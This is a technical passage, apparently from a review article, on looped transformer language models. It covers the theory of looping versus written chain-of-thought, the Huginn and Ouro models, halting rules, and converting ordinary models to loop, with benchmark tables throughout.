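They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens and used a 24-layer model of about a billion parameters as the reference. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better, and average scores on four groups of tests. Closed-book questions test how well the model has memorised facts. Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. In the "reasoning primitives" tests, the model has to give the value of a variable after a few assignments.

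| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping closed less than half of the gap in perplexity, which fits the earlier finding that models need parameters to store knowledge. It helped more with open-book questions and mathematics. The 12-layer block looped twice beat the 24-layer model on mathematics, despite having half as many layers of weights. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that looping biases a model towards reasoning and away from memorising. In another set of models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling of the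 number of loops added a similar number of points.

The looped model's advantage on primitives came almost entirely from look-ups, where it only has to find a value in the prompt. Half of the tests are of this kind, such as "a = 1, b = 2, c = 6, b = ?". The other half require following a chain one step further, as in "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, d = ?". The four-layer block looped six times scored about 89% on the look-ups, against 72% for the 24-layer model. On the tests with the further step, it scored 25%, against 23%.

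In one variation, the researchers looped only the middle layers and kept a separate prelude and coda. This model, with 12 layers' worth of weights, nearly matched the 24-layer model on closed-book questions (11.0 against 11.2) but lost its lead on mathematics. They also trained an ordinary 24-layer model, without a loop, using a loss term that pushed successive four-layer blocks to have similar weights. It scored 36.4 on mathematics and 57.2 on primitives, with a perplexity of 7.38. The benefit therefore seems to come from doing similar things at successive depths, and a literal loop is one way to enforce this.

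### Simulating written reasoning with loops

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that looping can reproduce written reasoning. For any ordinary transformer that writes *T* tokens of reasoning, there is a looped transformer with a slightly larger block that arrives at the same final token after *T* loops, without generating the intermediate tokens.

The construction appends *T* blank tokens to the prompt. In the first loop, the block computes what the original model would have predicted after the prompt. Extra layers find the highest-scoring token and produce the vector that represents it as input. Attention then moves this vector one position to the right, into the first blank. In the second loop, the block can read that vector like any other token, so it computes the second token of the reasoning and puts it in the second blank. A counter in the hidden state tracks the loop number, and a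 mask based on the counter protects the prompt and the blanks already filled. After *T* loops, the blanks contain the whole chain of thought as vectors.

The proof depends on several assumptions. The original model must always choose its highest-scoring token, with no ties. The number of written steps must be known in advance so that enough blanks can be provided. Calculations have limited precision, as in a real computer, and the vectors grow slightly, with the logarithm of the total length, so that they can store position numbers. The proof also assumes a small vocabulary. The part that picks the top token compares every token with every other, so a vocabulary of 100,000 would need a layer with about ten billion units.

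Loops are also a wasteful way to do this. Suppose the prompt has 60 tokens and the reasoning has 40. A model that writes out its reasoning can use its KV cache and process each of the 100 positions about once. The looped version processes all 100 positions in each of 40 loops, which makes 4,000 position computations in total.

The theorem is still important because it means that a looped model can compute anything that a model writing text can compute in the same number of steps, as long as the writing model chooses its tokens deterministically. However, the loop it describes imitates writing. In the graph puzzle, this loop would go through the tokens of "A connects to K" and "K connects to C" in order, and anyone who knew the construction could read them from the hidden state. A loop can also solve the puzzle in a very different way.

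### Three rounds instead of eight

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a looped transformer can solve connectivity in a number of loops that grows only logarithmically with the number of vertices. The method is repeated doubling. If there is a path from *i* to *k* and another from *k* to *j*, there is a path from *i* to *j*. Joining all such pairs of paths at once doubles the length of the paths the network has found.

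Write *B*ₗ(*i*, *j*) for the statement that a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from *i* to *j*. At the start, *B*₀(*i*, *j*) is true if *i* and *j* share an edge or are the same vertex. Each round then applies the rule

*B*ₗ₊₁(*i*, *j*) is true if, for some vertex *k*, both *B*ₗ(*i*, *k*) and *B*ₗ(*k*, *j*) are true.

In the puzzle, these facts along the route from A to H lead to the answer:

| Round | Longest path covered | Connections along the route |
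|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 edge | A–K, K–C, C–R, R–F, F–M, M–B, B–T, T–H |
| 1 | 2 edges | A–C, C–F, F–B, B–H |
| 2 | 4 edges | A–F, F–H |
| 3 | 8 edges | A–H |

Doubling takes three rounds, whereas spreading marks one edge at a time takes eight. For a path of about a thousand edges, doubling takes ten rounds.

The transformer has 17 prelude layers, a core of two layers and one coda layer. It has a position for every pair of vertices and another for every triple. In the first core layer, the position for the triple (*i*, *k*, *j*) checks whether both halves of the path exist. In the second, the position for the pair (*i*, *j*) checks whether they exist for at least one *k*. With 12 vertices, a path can have up to eleven edges, so the network runs four loops even though this path has only eight. Its effective depth is 17 + 2 × 4 + 1 = 26 layers.

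The construction keeps depth low by adding width. The graph takes up 12² = 144 tokens, and the triples need another 12³ = 1,728 blank ones. The number of blanks rises to about two million for 128 vertices, which 32 layers can handle, and to about 10²⁸ for the two billion vertices that 80 layers can handle. With this construction, at least, the depth bound allows graphs far larger than any real computer could process.

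A network can thus solve a multi-step problem without going through the steps a person would write. After one round of doubling, it has recorded that B leads to H, at the far end of the route, but has not yet connected A to R. After the second, it has two halves of the route that meet at F. Each round still depends on the one before, but there are only three, and none corresponds to a position along the route. Someone who looked for "K" in the first loop and "C" in the second could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network wasn't reasoning. The final state doesn't spell out a route either, since the network only needs to establish that one exists.

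Doubling works for other problems too. Suppose someone shuffles five cups eight times and asks where they end up. One can follow the shuffles in order, or combine adjacent shuffles in pairs to get four, then two, then one. Both methods give the same result because pairing the shuffles doesn't change their order. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one layer can do this for *n* shuffles in about log₂ *n* loops. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a more general version for regular languages, which cover any task that only requires tracking which of a fixed number of states something is in.

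### Which problems gain from loops, and which from text

To compare loops with written steps, theorists match each to a class of circuits. A circuit here is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and majority vote. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, where polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*. TC¹, TC² and higher classes keep the same limit on size but allow the depth to grow as log *n*, (log *n*)² and higher powers of log *n*.

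| What the model may use | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log *n* written steps | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log *n* loops, with blank tokens | TC¹, which includes connectivity |
| About (log *n*)ᵈ loops, with blank tokens | TCᵈ |
| Polynomially many written steps | P, everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves the match between loops and TCᵈ, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) refines it. If the model's numbers have constant precision, loops match a weaker family of circuits that lack majority gates. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the result on P to earlier work by Merrill and Sabharwal. According to the overview in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its written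 steps can simulate every Turing machine.

Log *n* written steps add nothing because so short a text can take only polynomially many forms, and a wide enough circuit can test all of them at once. For example, two possible tokens and ten steps give 1,024 possible texts. Loops avoid this limit because the hidden state carries much more information from one loop to the next.

Written reasoning looks stronger in the table because the last row allows far more steps than the others. Some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, seem to have no parallel shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, under a standard conjecture, a model can't solve these problems if its number of loops grows only as a power of log *n*. With as many loops as written steps, a looped model can match written reasoning through the simulation by Saunshi and colleagues. Doubling helps only when a problem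 splits into parts that the model can work out separately and then join.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares how many steps written and looped reasoning need for a calculation. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds. A model that writes produces one intermediate result at a time, so the number of written steps grows with the size of the calculation (seven additions). A looped model can do all the additions in a round together, so the number of loops grows with the calculation's depth (three rounds). The same is true of Coconut, which feeds the final hidden state back as the next input in place of a token.

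From this they prove that in (log *n*)ᵏ steps, written reasoning can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, while the same number of loops can solve every problem in TCᵏ. To prove the limit on written reasoning, they divide the text into chunks of log *n* tokens, each of which a constant-depth circuit can replace. Loops are then strictly more powerful for the same number of steps if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which most theorists expect but nobody has proved.

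Xu and Sato make generous assumptions about the looped transformer: it may use a different network for each input length, and the network may be as large as the whole calculation. A loop also does more work than a written step, since it updates every position. Xu and Sato reply that the two take comparable time in practice, because a model that writes spends much of its time fetching the KV cache from memory, while loops make better use of parallel hardware.

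In the other direction, Xu and Sato prove that models that sample text can solve some counting and sampling problems that looped models cannot, even if both get polynomially many steps. The advantage comes from randomness, because later steps can use the random choices made when sampling earlier tokens. Consider the formula "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Of the 16 ways to make A, B, C and D true or false, 7 make it true. For formulas of this form with hundreds of variables, there is an efficient random method for estimating that number to any desired accuracy, but no known efficient deterministic one. A model that writes can run the random method by generating random cases and checking them.

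This result rests on two assumptions that are easier to question. The first is that efficient random methods can approximate some counts that no efficient deterministic method can. Many complexity theorists suspect instead that randomness never gives more than a modest speed-up, and a general form of that conjecture would make this assumption false. The second is that the hidden steps are deterministic. The argument would no longer apply if a designer added random numbers to the hidden state at each loop. Text has the advantage here because sampling it introduces randomness, not because it is readable.

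### What training finds

None of these proofs involves training. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce errors on examples. It may produce a method that works only for inputs like those examples, even if weights for a fully general method exist.

In some cases, training does find the general method. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Gatmiry and co-authors proved this in 2024 for looped transformers on in-context linear regression. The block that minimises the training loss performs one step of gradient descent per loop, with an adjustment that speeds up convergence. This is much stronger than an existence proof, but it covers only one simple, well-understood task.

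Merrill and Sabharwal tested their predictions on shuffles of five objects. They trained ordinary transformers of various depths on sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 to 8 in their proofs. Doubling a model's width added only about seven shuffles. According to the fitted lines, a 24-layer model can handle about 310 shuffles, while a six-layer model twice as wide can handle about 30. So the models seem to have learned a method as efficient as the doubling method, at least in the best run at each size. But these models had separate weights in every layer, and a looped model would have to learn one block that works in every round.

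The regression results of Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite. When the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, the looped model did worse than the standard one, even though gradient descent can in principle handle the larger inputs equally well with an adjusted step size. They conclude that the looped model had learned to imitate the algorithm on the kind of data it had seen, but had not found one that works on any input.

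Xu and Sato trained looped transformers on connectivity. On graphs with 32 vertices, accuracy was 81% with two loops, 96% with four and 99% with six. As the graphs grew, the number of loops needed to stay accurate rose only logarithmically, as the theory predicts for doubling. But in random graphs, the shortest path between two connected vertices also tends to grow only logarithmically, so a network that spread marks one edge per loop could produce much the same curve. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which of the two methods the trained networks used.

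## February 2025: Huginn, a language model trained to loop a variable number of times

The looped models in the experiments so far were small, and most solved a single kind of problem. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a general language model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens, varying the number of loops at random. They called it Huginn, after a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought".

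Huginn's developers chose looping partly for practical reasons. A model needs long worked examples to learn written reasoning and a large context window to use it, whereas a looped model can train on ordinary text. They also thought it wasteful to squeeze every intermediate result into a single word, and hoped that a model with few parameters but a lot of computation would learn general methods instead of memorising.

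### One forward pass

Huginn has two prelude layers, a core of four layers and two coda layers. Write *x* for the tokens of the prompt, *P* for the prelude, *R* for the core, *C* for the coda and *r* for the number of loops. A forward pass computes

*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*₀ = random numbers

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*

*p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ).

The prelude turns each token into a vector *e* of 5,280 numbers. The hidden state *s* is the same size but starts as random noise. At the start of each loop, a learned matrix maps *e* and the current *s*, 10,560 numbers in all, to 5,280 numbers for the first core layer. After the last loop, the coda converts the state into *p*, a probability for each of the 65,536 tokens in the vocabulary.

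Supplying *e* at every loop is the same idea as recall in the maze networks. Because the starting state is random, the core has to reach a good answer from any starting point. This encourages path independence, meaning that the core arrives at the same result each time. Unlike the Universal Transformer, Huginn gives its core no signal for the loop number. When the researchers tried adding one, the models could no longer extrapolate to more loops.

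With *r* loops, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, which is 8 layers for one loop, 36 for eight, 132 for 32 and 260 for 64. It uses the same eight layers' worth of weights in every case.

### Training the model to use its loops

For each small batch of text, the training program drew a number of loops in two stages:

τ from a normal distribution with mean log 32 − ⅛ and standard deviation ½

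*r* = 1 + a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean exp(τ).

The number of loops drawn during training averaged 33. Most draws were lower, but roughly one in twenty exceeded 64, so the model had some training on long runs. Every token in a batch got the same number of loops, so training didn't teach the model to use more loops on harder tokens.

To reduce the memory needed for intermediate states, Geiping and colleagues traced errors back through only the last eight loops, however many the model ran. The prelude still learned from every batch, because its output enters at each loop. But the eight-loop limit meant that training never directly credited an early step for a result that appeared more than eight loops later. The core could still learn a long procedure if each short stretch of it improved the answer, but a procedure whose first steps helped only much later would be harder to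 learn.

The first two attempts at full-scale training failed. In the first, each loop mixed information between positions until the hidden state was almost the same at every token, and the model stopped improving. For the second, the researchers changed how the model scaled its vectors and introduced the learned matrix that combines *e* and *s*. This model recovered from an early collapse, but its perplexity was the same with one loop as with 32 because it had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop.

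For the third run, they normalised the vectors before and after each part of a layer and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. This time the model improved with more loops. The second run's failure shows that a large effective depth does not guarantee that a model will pass the test of serial dependence. That model also had an effective depth of 132 layers, but it would have failed the test because its later loops made no use of the earlier ones.

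The researchers had enough computing time for only one complete training run, on 4,096 processors of the Frontier supercomputer. They had not tested their mixture of training data beforehand, and they skipped the usual step of lowering the learning rate towards the end.

### Accuracy by number of loops

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score 25%. SciQ has science questions that mostly require recall. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The ARC challenge set has harder school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions from many subjects.

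| Loops | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Huginn nearly reached its best SciQ score with eight loops. Its MMLU score was still close to chance at that point and never rose far above that level. Going from 16 loops to 32 added less than a point on each of the four tests.

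Loops made a bigger difference on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model got none right with one loop and 42% with 32. A version that averaged the weights from many points in training reached 47% with 64 loops. In a small test of addition, accuracy on one-digit numbers rose steadily with the number of loops, but the model needed more than 16 loops to add two- and three-digit numbers correctly with any consistency.

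The number of useful loops also depended on the prompt. On the ARC challenge set, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 when it included one solved example, and after about 32 when it included 25 to 50. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the model uses the extra loops to extract more information from the examples.

The Huginn paper also argues that the model is better at reasoning about its context than at recalling facts. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, adding a relevant fact to the prompt raised Huginn's score by 11 points, from 38.2% to 49.2%. But the same addition raised the score of Pythia-12b, an ordinary transformer, by 12.6 points, so this is weak evidence that looping caused the gain.

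A more informative comparison is with a twin model that had the same layers and training data but always ran the core once. After 180 billion tokens, the twin scored 2% on GSM8K, against 10% for Huginn with 32 loops. On SciQ the gap was much smaller in proportion, 73% against 81%. Over the rest of training, Huginn's GSM8K score rose from 10% to 42% with 32 loops but stayed at zero with one loop, so what the model learned about these problems helped only when it repeated the core. However, the twin ran 8 layers per token where Huginn ran 132, so the comparison shows that looping helps for a given number of parameters but doesn't show whether it helps for a given amount of computation. Geiping and colleagues write that this second comparison remains to be done.

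### Where the gains stop

Accuracy on most benchmarks stopped improving by about 64 to 72 loops, and further loops did not lower it. On the ARC challenge set, the score stayed between 37.0% and 37.9% from 32 loops to 1,024, an effective depth of 4,100 layers. Huginn thus avoided the overthinking that had ruined the early maze networks. The researchers take this as evidence of a "genuinely stable iterative algorithm". But the later maze networks achieved more, because they used hundreds of extra loops to solve larger mazes, while Huginn's extra loops barely changed its scores.

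Later measurements show the same levelling off. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports the released model's scores on artificial tasks. On the "circuit" task, accuracy rose from zero with four loops to 45% with 32 and was still 45% with 256. More loops can't help if the core hasn't learned a useful step to repeat, and on the "hops" task accuracy never got above 0.2%.

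In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of Huginn and tested them on GSM8K. A copy trained to stop early scored 27.1% with 8 loops and 37.2% with 16. Another copy scored 39.3% with the full 32, so the last 16 loops seem to have added little. Ouro, a later looped model with 2.6 billion parameters and only four loops, scored about 87% in the same study, so Huginn's scores are now mainly of historical interest.

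### What "equivalent to 50 billion parameters" means

The abstract of the first version of the Huginn paper says that the model improves "up to a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters". The model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, tomg-group-umd's *Huginn-0125*, gives the formula behind this figure. The core has about 1.5 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 2 billion, so *r* loops use as many as a fixed stack with

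1.5*r* + 2 billion

parameters would. With 32 loops this is 50 billion, with eight it is 14 billion, and with 64 it is 98 billion. Huginn with 32 loops does roughly as much arithmetic for each token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. It doesn't hold as much knowledge as such a model, and the figure is no guide to how accurate it is.

By the paper's estimate, training Huginn took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer on the same number of tokens. The table below compares Huginn with OLMo-2 32B, an ordinary model of that size, at a checkpoint where it had also seen 800 billion tokens. HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs. On GSM8K, both models wrote out their reasoning. Huginn's GSM8K score in the table was measured without a chat format; using one raises it to 42%.

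| Model | MMLU | ARC challenge | GSM8K | HumanEval | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 32 loops | 31.4 | 38.2 | 34.6 | 23.2 | 201 |
| OLMo-2 32B, 800 billion tokens | 59.5 | 54.7 | 32.4 | 17.7 | 283 |

With similar computation, the ordinary model did far better on exam questions, and Huginn did slightly better on mathematics and programming. But Huginn's training data leaned heavily towards mathematics and code, and included GSM8K problems, presumably from the benchmark's training set, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loops from that of the data.

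Huginn was also slower than a model with nine times as many parameters, although the researchers had not optimised their software for speed. It needed less memory, because a computer has to hold only 3.5 billion parameters. When Geiping and colleagues published a version of the paper at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, its abstract no longer mentioned the 50 billion figure.

### Stopping when the prediction settles

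A user can set the number of loops for a whole text, but stopping early on easy tokens would be more efficient. Huginn can do this without a trained halting unit like those in ACT and PonderNet. Because it was trained with random loop counts, its coda can turn the hidden state into a prediction after any loop. Geiping and colleagues stop looping on a token when two successive predictions are nearly the same.

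They measure the difference with the KL divergence, which for a new distribution *p* and a previous one *q* is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. Suppose only three tokens are in play. After one loop their probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and after the next they are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The divergence is

0.70 × log(0.70/0.60) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.25) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.15) ≈ 0.023.

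The threshold is 0.0005, so the model continues. If the next loop gives 0.71, 0.195 and 0.095, the divergence is about 0.0003, and the model stops and generates a token.

On GSM8K, the rule lowered the weight-averaged version's accuracy only slightly, from 46.6% with a fixed number of loops to 44.4%. With a cruder rule that stopped the model once its top choice had stayed the same for five loops, accuracy was only 26.5%. Waiting for ten loops raised it to 41.9%. Apparently, the top choice can stay the same for several loops and then change to a better one.

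The evidence that the model needs more loops for harder problems is mixed. Harder benchmarks did need more loops. But when the researchers applied the halting rule to MMLU questions, the model stopped earliest on high-school mathematics and took an average of 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios. The model got many sums wrong, so mathematics wasn't obviously easier for it. The rule detects when the prediction stops changing, which may happen sooner when there is only one natural next word, whether or not the model has solved the problem.

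Suppose a token stops early, after 12 loops, and a later token runs for 20. The earlier token has no keys and values from loops 13 to 20 for the later one to attend to, so Huginn uses its latest ones, from loop 12. These are compatible because the same weights produce the keys and values in every loop. For the same reason, Huginn can keep only the last few loops' entries in its KV cache, and doing so did not lower its scores.

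Sharing the cache also weakens the rule that results from higher layers can return to lower ones only through text. The first loops at a new token can read what the last loops computed at earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues point out that this makes the computation deeper than the number of loops suggests. They also tried another way to carry results forward without text, starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise. This reduced the number of loops needed by one or two per token.

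### Settling, circling and drifting

To see what the model does as it loops, the researchers tracked the hidden state at individual tokens. They measured its distance from the state after 128 loops and plotted its path along the six directions in which the states varied most.

At many tokens the state settles at a fixed point, as it did at the tokens of "Goethe" in a question about *Faust*. At others it moves in a circle, as it did at "3" in a problem about someone who makes a three-egg omelette every morning. At a few it drifts steadily in one direction, a pattern the researchers call a slider. They found one at "wrong" in a message that asked for help making a bomb and said that someone at school had "really wronged" the writer. The states around those words were also especially slow to settle, and the model refused the request. When the researchers restarted from different random states,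 the same tokens led to the same fixed points, circles or drifts.

Geiping and colleagues suggest that circling could help the model with arithmetic, as periodic patterns seem to do in some ordinary transformers, and that drifting could let it count the loops. They describe key parts of the bomb question as more "deliberated" than the rest, and see the paths as a sign that the model is learning new ways to reason in latent space.

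The plots don't establish that much, because they cover only a handful of examples and the researchers did not alter a path to see whether the answer would change. When a state settles slowly, the model is still computing at that token, but it could just as easily be resolving an unusual phrase as weighing a response. The researchers also hope that a looped model could explore several directions at once, which would be relevant to the comparison test, but they report no experiment on this.

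There is slightly more evidence on whether the model revises its answers. The researchers recorded whether its answer to each of 400 questions was right after different numbers of loops. On BIG-Bench, a collection of varied, often difficult tasks, early answers switched between right and wrong almost chaotically, while on SciQ they changed more smoothly. Later loops can therefore change an earlier answer, but it isn't clear from these results whether the model had found a mistake or just hadn't settled on an answer yet.

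### Loops together with written reasoning

Huginn generates text one token at a time and does all its looping before it outputs each token. It can chat and write out its reasoning like other language models, without further training for either after the main run. With 32 loops per token, writing 100 tokens can reach 13,200 layer applications in sequence, each depending on the one before.

Huginn scored 42% and 47% on GSM8K with this combination, when the prompt included eight worked solutions and the model wrote out its own steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the model was told to give only the answer, its score rose only from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32. The loops mostly helped the model write a good solution, and could not replace writing out the steps.

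Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning in hidden states is harder to oversee than readable text. But they consider it "not dissimilar" to what already happens in the middle layers of ordinary transformers, and expect the same methods of analysis to work on both. On that view, looping only gives the model more of the computation that a forward pass already does. Training such a model from scratch is also expensive, and *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) addresses this by adding loops to existing models.

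## Mid-2025 to 2026: larger looped models with fewer loops

Huginn averaged 33 loops in training. Most of the larger looped models that followed it run only two or four. Their developers trained on far more text, up to 28 trillion tokens compared with Huginn's 800 billion, so each extra loop added more computation to their training. Some also found that many loops made training unstable.

### Ouro and its exit gate

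Researchers from ByteDance and several universities released Ouro in October 2025 and revised their paper in July 2026. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and one with 2.6 billion in 48. Both use the whole stack as the core, with no separate prelude or coda, and run it up to four times, for an effective depth of up to 96 or 192 layers.

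The researchers began with eight loops, but the training loss kept spiking. They suspected that small disturbances were growing from one loop to the next, and after 3 trillion tokens they cut the loops to four. They then continued training to 7.7 trillion tokens.

Ouro decides when to stop with an exit gate, which works much like the halting unit in PonderNet. After each loop the gate produces the probability of stopping now, and the fourth loop takes whatever probability remains. For each token, the training loss is

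*p*₁ℓ₁ + *p*₂ℓ₂ + *p*₃ℓ₃ + *p*₄ℓ₄ − β × *H*(*p*),

where *p*ₜ is the probability of stopping after loop *t* and ℓₜ is the prediction error after that loop. *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the four probabilities, which is highest when they are equal, and β sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the gate would drift towards always using four loops. Later loops predict slightly better, so training shifts probability to them, which gives them more of the training signal and makes them better still. PonderNet's term favoured early stopping, whereas Ouro's treats all four loops alike.

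In a second stage, the researchers froze the language model and trained only the gate. They measured how much each loop reduced the prediction error, called this *I*, and set the target probability of continuing to

σ(50 × (*I* − 0.005)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a loop cuts the error by 0.1, the target is 0.99. If it doesn't cut the error at all, the target is 0.44, so the training pushes hard for continuing after a useful loop but only mildly for stopping after a useless one.

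The user chooses a threshold at run time, and the model stops once the accumulated probability of stopping reaches that threshold. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 after the first three loops. The accumulated probabilities are 0.10, 0.46 and 0.73, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model stops after the third loop.

On MMLU, the smaller Ouro scored about 40% with one loop, 60% with two and 67% with four. With the trained gate it averaged 2.5 loops and scored 66%, only about a point lower than with four. But a much simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state changes by less than a set amount, scored within one or two points of the gate. These averages don't show whether the gate responds to difficulty itself.

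### Ouro against larger models

The table compares Ouro's base models, running four loops, with ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH500 is a set of competition math problems.

| Model | MMLU | BBH | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 59.6 | 77.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 74.6 | 80.5 | 90.9 | 78.7 |
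| Qwen3 8B | 76.6 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 84.8 |

Ouro roughly matched models with three times as many parameters. It was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, while the Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion. Its clearest advantage was in mathematics, which may be partly because the last stage of its training included 90 billion tokens of question-and-answer material, some with worked solutions. The version of Ouro 2.6B trained to write out its reasoning had more mixed results. It narrowly beat Qwen3 8B on one set of olympiad problems (76.4% to 75.3%) but lost on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam (64.7% to 73.0%) and on graduate-level science questions.

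Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue that such comparisons should be based on computation rather than parameter count. Ouro 2.6B runs its 2.6 billion parameters four times, which takes about as much computation as running 10.4 billion once, so they would compare it with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. By this measure, Ouro 2.6B did slightly more computation per token than Qwen3 8B.

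### Storing knowledge and using it

The Ouro paper also examines whether loops help a model store facts or use them. To test storage, the researchers generated biographies of up to 500,000 imaginary people, each with a gender, birth date, university, major and employer. They trained small models, with 1 to 40 million parameters, to memorise the biographies. Because the attributes were random, a model could predict them only by storing them, so the researchers could calculate how many bits each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used one loop or four.

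To test how well models use knowledge, they gave them arithmetic expressions and asked for the answer immediately. The expression "+ × *a b c*" means *a* × *b* + *c*, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. If *a*, *b* and *c* are 5, 7 and 4, the sum is 39 and the answer is 39 − 23 = 16. The model needs few facts but has to combine them in the right order. The table gives accuracy for expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

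| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, looped four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, looped twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 distinct layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Three layers looped four times unroll into a twelve-layer network, so a network with twelve distinct layers could do the same computation. It scored low on the longest expressions because training didn't find that solution within its budget. Looping seems to have made the repeated procedure easier to learn. This supports Saunshi and colleagues' conclusion that looping favours reasoning over memorising, and adds a direct measurement of the memorising.

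*Beyond Parameters* (2025) separates memory from reasoning in a similar way. It argues that reusing parameters gives a model "virtual logical depth", which can improve reasoning without adding parameters. On this view, a good system would combine a strong reasoning core with a small memory and look up other facts elsewhere. The biography results fit the part about memory, since looping left storage unchanged. But many questions need both memory and reasoning, and a model can't combine facts it never stored.

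### Giving each token its own number of loops

Ouro's gate decides after each loop whether to continue, but a router can make that decision in advance. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) uses small routers to give different tokens different numbers of loops, and compares two routing methods. With token choice, the router assigns each token a number of loops at the start. With expert choice, each loop selects the tokens it will process.

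*MoR4Rec* (2026), which adapts the method to recommender systems, explains token choice step by step. After a first layer that runs once, the router calculates a probability for each possible number of loops and picks the most likely. The second loop then processes only the tokens assigned at least two loops, the third only those assigned at least three, and so on. If four tokens receive 1, 3, 2 and 1 loops, the shared block processes four tokens, then two, then one. That makes seven token updates, compared with twelve if every token had three loops.

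As with ACT, training can't smoothly adjust a choice between whole numbers of loops. *MoR4Rec* therefore multiplies the block's output by the router's probability for the chosen number, so that training can raise or lower that probability according to whether the output helped.

With token choice, tokens can get different numbers of loops, but the router has to predict how many each token needs from the first layer's output alone. If a token turns out to be harder than predicted, it gets no extra loops.

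### Converting an ordinary model

*Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* describes how to add loops to TinyLlama, an ordinary 22-layer model. The first four layers become the prelude, layers 11 to 18 become the core and the last four become the coda. The method discards layers 5 to 10, which leaves about 73% of the original parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. As in Huginn, a new matrix feeds the prelude's output into every loop.

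This works because all the layers share one running sum, so a late layer can partly use a state that an even later layer produced. But removing layers damages the model. The researchers repaired it by training first on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then on a mixture with more mathematics. They also started with few loops and raised the average gradually, which saved computation.

After this treatment, a converted TinyLlama trained with an average of four loops scored 26.5% on GSM8K with one loop and 51.2% with 32. The original model, given the same extra training data, scored 45.2%. On the ARC challenge set, the converted model scored slightly higher than the original, 37.7% to 36.5%, but would have scored lower without the repair stage. In separate tests that accounted for the extra training computation, converted versions of TinyLlama, OLMo and Llama also beat the originals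 at mathematics.

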